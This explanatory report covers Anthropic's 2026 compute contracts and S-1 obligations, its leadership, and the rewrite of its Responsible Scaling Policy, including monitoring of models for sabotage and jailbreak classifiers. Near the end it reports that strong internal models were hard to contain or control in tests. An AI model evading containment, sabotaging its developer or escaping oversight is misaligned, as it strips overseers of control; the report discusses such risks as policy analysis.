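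In June 2026 lenders led by Apollo and Blackstone, two investment firms, financed a large purchase of TPUs for Anthropic. A company created solely for the deal borrows about $35 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. The lenders could lose money if Anthropic stopped paying and used TPUs were worth little, so Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt, Cape Fear Advisors found. Broadcom therefore profits from selling the chips but bears much of the loss if Anthropic fails. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the deal closed, describes a last slice of about $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. It lists the reported sites as data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

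In July Anthropic took a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf site in Kentucky, for delivery from late 2027. Around the end of September it began signing contracts for what it calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and operate the data centres, while Anthropic leases the equipment inside them. The rent for that equipment is $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Tully reports that in some cases Anthropic will buy the chips itself. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic is taking on much of the risk that cloud companies used to carry for it, in the hope of paying less in the long run.

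Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its chip rent. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If it borrowed the full amount on the first day and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

### What Anthropic owes and what it earns

Anthropic published most of these obligations in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It filed the first public version on 26 October 2026 and an amendment on 2 November.

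Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to an estimate in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The rest went mainly to research and training. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would be 27% of the total. It also gives $9.7 billion for research compute, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs. None of these figures separates pretraining from reinforcement learning.

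The future bills are much larger. In the amendment, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*). Lower totals from the same autumn, such as $518 billion or $630 billion, cover fewer contracts or come from earlier drafts. The September figures below come from a draft seen by Reuters, as retold by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

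| Supplier | Amount | Date of figure | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud | $121.3 billion | November 2026 | Anthropic pays any shortfall in its usage | Rijo, Dina |
| Amazon | $110 billion | September 2026 | Seven to ten years | Dina |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | September 2026 | Seven to ten years | Dina |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | October 2026 | Through 2029, easier to leave | Forlini, Dina |
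| Equipment leases tied to Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | September 2026 | Leases on chips | Dina |

The rows don't add up to the total, because they come from different dates and leave out smaller suppliers and later leases. Tully looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion of that, or 70%.

Compute also pushed Anthropic from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it said costs "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The donation charge alone is larger than the loss, but the company would also have broken even if the short-term compute had cost about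 11% less. If the SpaceX contract counts as short-term, as its notice period suggests, it would account for $3.75 billion of the $5.0 billion.

Anthropic has long contracts with its suppliers, but about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June, customers' outstanding contractual obligations to Anthropic came to about $10.8 billion. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $68 billion, so the $895.4 billion in payments to suppliers equals roughly thirteen years of revenue. The payments are spread over as much as two decades, but Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue still has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover them. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the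 second quarter to 47% in the third.

The commitments also make a long pause in training more expensive, because Anthropic has to pay whether or not a run goes ahead. It could use some of the idle chips to serve customers, but only if there were enough demand.

To limit the financial risk, Anthropic offers customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, and it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. So far, its revenue per dollar of compute has risen from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to just over two dollars in the second quarter of 2026.

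The reserves would give Anthropic several years to adjust if growth disappointed. They would not cover the contracts themselves, and customers' minimum commitments are still tiny compared with Anthropic's own. Zvi Mowshowitz worries more that Anthropic will order too little compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments and says the company will need more. If demand keeps growing quickly and Anthropic has ordered too little, it would again have to rent compute at short notice, as it did in the third quarter.

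### Patil and McCandlish

Anthropic hired Rahul Patil as chief technology officer in October 2025, after a summer when demand outgrew its systems. In July it announced weekly limits on subscribers' use of Claude Code, its programming tool, because some were running it around the clock. In August, bugs made Claude's answers worse. By the time Patil arrived, Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers.

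Patil came from Stripe, a payments company, where he had also been chief technology officer. Before that he held senior engineering jobs at Microsoft and in the cloud divisions of Amazon and Oracle, so he had worked for two of Anthropic's main suppliers. He had experience keeping very large services running, which was Anthropic's most visible problem at the time. Anthropic put him in charge of engineering across product, compute, infrastructure, inference, data science and security.

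Patil replaced Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who had helped write OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. McCandlish became chief architect to concentrate on large-scale training. According to the announcement, he would be "continuing to lead pretraining" while taking on research productivity and reinforcement learning infrastructure.

That is hard to reconcile with Joseph's title. Y Combinator introduced him as head of pretraining that same autumn, and Karpathy joined Joseph's team in May 2026. Most likely McCandlish oversees the whole area as an executive and Joseph runs the team. But Anthropic does not appear to have explained how they divide the work or whether Joseph reports to McCandlish, and the arrangement may have changed since 2025.

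Patil's role similarly overlaps with that of Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. Patil is responsible for compute and infrastructure, and Brown's job is to obtain both. A natural division would be for Brown's group to sign the contracts and bring the capacity into service while Patil's engineers build the software that runs on it. Anthropic does not seem to have said how they divide the work or whether Brown reports to Patil.

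Brown and McCandlish are two of the seven co-founders, who after the share sale will together control a special share with 50.1% of the stockholders' general vote. That vote does not extend to the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. Patil and Joseph have no part in the special share, a difference that the four men's job titles don't show.

### Brown and the compute team

Brown was an engineer before he worked on AI. In IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026), whose headline wrongly identifies him as CEO, he says a conversation with friends more than a decade ago led him to switch to AI. He went to OpenAI, where he was first author of the GPT-3 paper, and then co-founded Anthropic. He therefore knows from his own work what a training run needs from the chips he buys.

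Tom Blomfield, who co-founded the British bank Monzo and the payments company GoCardless, left Y Combinator in July 2026 to join Anthropic's compute team (Constantin, 2026, *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic*). His background is in finance rather than hardware, which may be useful because much of the work is negotiating contracts and loans. Sihao Huang also joined the compute effort in 2026.

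The other hires have more to do with hardware. In August the compute team hired Amir Salek, a veteran of Google's chip work, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). John M. Wilson, Google's head of data-centre design, followed in October, according to Udinmwen's *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic needed a data-centre designer less when it rented finished capacity from cloud companies. Under Anthropic Direct, it has to decide what goes into the buildings, and it bears more of the cost if the design is wrong.

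## The revised safety policy and the case for frontier training, 2025 to 2026

The policy that Joseph defended in 2024 was first put to serious use in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic did not know whether the model needed them. It called the step precautionary and said it might relax the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 could not give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

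### ASL-3 in use

The main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read a user's prompts and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work repeatedly and could guide someone through the whole process of making a weapon. It did not try to block isolated facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

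Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which works because the files are so large. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example fills two terabytes. Copying it would take about half an hour at a gigabyte a second, but 23 days at a megabyte a second.

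Anthropic had loosened the policy twice that spring. In March it dropped its promise to define the next safety level before building models at the current one, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. On 14 May, about a week before the launch, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that large-scale weapons misuse was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but relaxing the requirement about a week before applying it invites suspicion.

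Joseph had predicted that safety work would go faster if the company's revenue depended on it, and the classifiers, which Anthropic says it developed to comply with ASL-3, support his prediction. His yellow and red lines worked less well. By February 2026 Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models have appeared by the time such a trial ends.

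Tests of AI research ability had the same problem. That February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

### The argument for version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. The new version, 3.0, opens with an argument about collective action, based on the premise that catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer. That premise is hard to dispute, since a weapon made with a rival's model would kill as many people as one made with Claude.

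Anthropic claims that a careful company can make the world less safe by pausing alone. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The harm would depend largely on how long the pause lasted. After two months, the company would still have its researchers and existing models, but after three years it may have lost the customers who pay for its research.

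Anthropic expected a long pause because one company probably cannot build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, describes SL5, the top level on its security scale for model weights, as "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy rewrite, thought Anthropic might well have models within two years that needed protection against states. He saw no way to provide that protection in time without stopping development, potentially for years.

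The remaining premise is that governments will not solve the problem soon enough. Joseph had expected them to heed a warning once the evidence was clearer. In 2026 Anthropic reported that the evidence was still unclear and that American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

If all this is true, promising to pause alone is a mistake. But every other company can use the same argument, and then none of them pauses, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. Karnofsky answers that the companies do not all share that preference. He thinks some developers not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. That is plausible, but his case then depends on a judgment about particular competitors, whom he did not name.

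### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 has one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and another of safeguards it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep the risk low.

| Capability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that use or theft of the model will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe |
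| Helps expert teams make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threat | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Could sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily, such as an AI company | Report its abilities, its tendencies and how staff monitor it | Make a strong argument that it will not commit such sabotage |
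| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Carry out security projects, detailed logging, alignment tests and outside review | Make a strong argument covering state attackers, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the model's own goals |

The old policy contained some of the right-hand column as commitments. Anthropic now says it cannot promise to follow that column alone.

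To keep pressure on its staff, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. They include unconventional security projects, central records of all critical development work that AI can search for suspicious behaviour, and an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than everyone in its public bug-hunting programme combined. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades itself on them and says it will try not to weaken goals just because it missed them. By 2 April it had met two, one of which required it only to launch the security projects, not to make them succeed.

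Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. A report must cover an unreleased model if the company uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or otherwise thinks it adds significant risk. This matters for Joseph's team because a model can be dangerous inside the company long before its release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals pose the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

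Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that reaches the AI research threshold in the table's last row) and omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic had the first report reviewed before it had to, and METR (2026) found that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

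**When Anthropic would still delay.** Appendix A of the policy describes two situations in which Anthropic commits to delaying development and release:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay for as long as that takes or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
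- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument for its own. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.

If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. The appendix leaves out the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not committed to waiting in that case, and it judges for itself whether the evidence is clear enough to place it in one of the other two cases.

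The next three versions changed much less. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Trust its role in outside reviews. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updating the risk assessment of a single model between reports.

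### Defenders and critics of the change

Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training. His claim goes further than the policy, since Appendix A makes sense only if a delay sometimes helps. Semafor quotes a narrower claim from the same coverage, that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

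Karnofsky's best argument for the revised policy is that he expects staff to describe risk more candidly when less depends on their conclusions. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he does not think anyone made an unreasonable decision.

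Researchers at GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, were unhappy with the change at first but came to accept it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a costly signal that the danger was serious, and a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

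But they had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy contained an escape clause. When Joseph discussed the clause in 2024, it covered only an extreme emergency. That October, Anthropic added a footnote widening the clause to let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic could have left the promise to pause in its policy and used the clause when a pause was required. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise openly is better.

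They are less persuaded that Anthropic had to give up so much. It could have promised minimum staffing for the Roadmap goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level, and neither commitment would have depended on what competitors did. They add that a company that thinks only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it.

### Joseph's statements beside the new policy

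In 2024, Joseph argued against a pause because it would leave the frontier to careless companies. That is now Anthropic's official argument. But he also said that Anthropic should stop if it lacked the safeguards for a dangerous model, even at the risk of falling behind permanently, and Anthropic has dropped that as a general rule. He described the clause about rivals as a last resort, whereas under version 3.0, when Anthropic has to delay depends largely on what rivals do.

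Joseph's promise to refuse to train a model in breach of the policy does not cover this change, because Anthropic amended the policy rather than breaching it. The board can amend the RSP after consulting the Trust, and the company published the new version with its reasons. Joseph relied on the need for the board, the leadership and the staff to go along, which protects against a rogue executive but offers little protection when the leadership itself wants to change the rules.

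Joseph made a more relevant remark to 80,000 Hours in 2024, when he said that people should lose trust in Anthropic if it changed the policy in a way that added risk. Whether the rewrite added risk depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, so readers who believe it would never have paused can conclude that the rewrite gave up little and brought more information. But many readers took the promise to pause at face value, and for them the rewrite removed the main protection against a dangerous training run. None of this shows what Joseph thinks of version 3.0.

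The rewrite also weakened the commercial pressure for safety work that he liked in the old policy. Missing a Roadmap goal does not block a launch, as a missing safeguard could under the old policy. Karnofsky hopes that public embarrassment and poor performance reviews will create enough pressure, but concedes that this is an open question.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic set the AI research threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In version 3.1, it explained that AI must double the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just the productivity of researchers, presumably because more productive researchers would still have to wait for chips and experiments.

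On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of how close Anthropic was. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

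*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. So Brown's contracts are not the main cause. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

These figures can't be applied directly to the policy, because METR compared the current pace with a later period than 2018–2024. If progress in METR's baseline period was already at least 6% faster than the 2018–2024 average, then 1.9 times that pace is at least double the older one. If only the part due to AI counts, 80% of the extra speed gives 1.72 times the baseline pace, and the baseline would have to be about 16% faster than the older average to reach double. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold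 looked already crossed.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

An earlier disagreement shows why the hidden part matters. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed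 the early warning threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 filing that it had met the threshold. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Under version 3.0, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the plan in the last row of the table. It has to complete significant security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test Claude's alignment systematically, improve its search for jailbreaks, and submit its Risk Reports to at least one outside reviewer. It has to pause only if one of the two situations in Appendix A applies. Because several companies are releasing models of similar strength, Anthropic will find it hard to show a clear lead.

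The old policy would have been much more awkward because its highest AI research threshold had the same working definition, and Karnofsky believed that crossing it would require Anthropic to pause or slow down. If Anthropic had kept that policy, it would probably have had to stop, use the escape clause or argue that it had not really crossed the threshold in November, less than nine months after the rewrite.

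### Training and safety in late 2026

Anthropic's leaders still say that a safety-minded company should train frontier models, but they increasingly ask governments to control the pace. In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for governments to have the power to block dangerous systems. By September he was urging the whole industry to slow down, Brinsa reports, and his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He also joined more than 1,300 employees of AI companies in asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to Clark. These appeals fit the argument for version 3.0, since rules that bind everyone would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. They also address part of GovAI's complaint about campaigning, though signing an appeal is a much smaller sacrifice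 for a company than pausing.

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company may slow down or hold back.

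That reply challenges Joseph's old defence of capabilities work, that safety researchers need frontier models to study. They can study a model only after his team has trained it, and if the company cannot reliably contain it, the danger begins as soon as it is trained. Amodei has postponed the next large pretraining run from November to January, which gives the researchers some time with the models they already have. If competitors keep training in the meantime, the delay will also be a small test of the claim that a careful company can make the world less safe by stopping alone.
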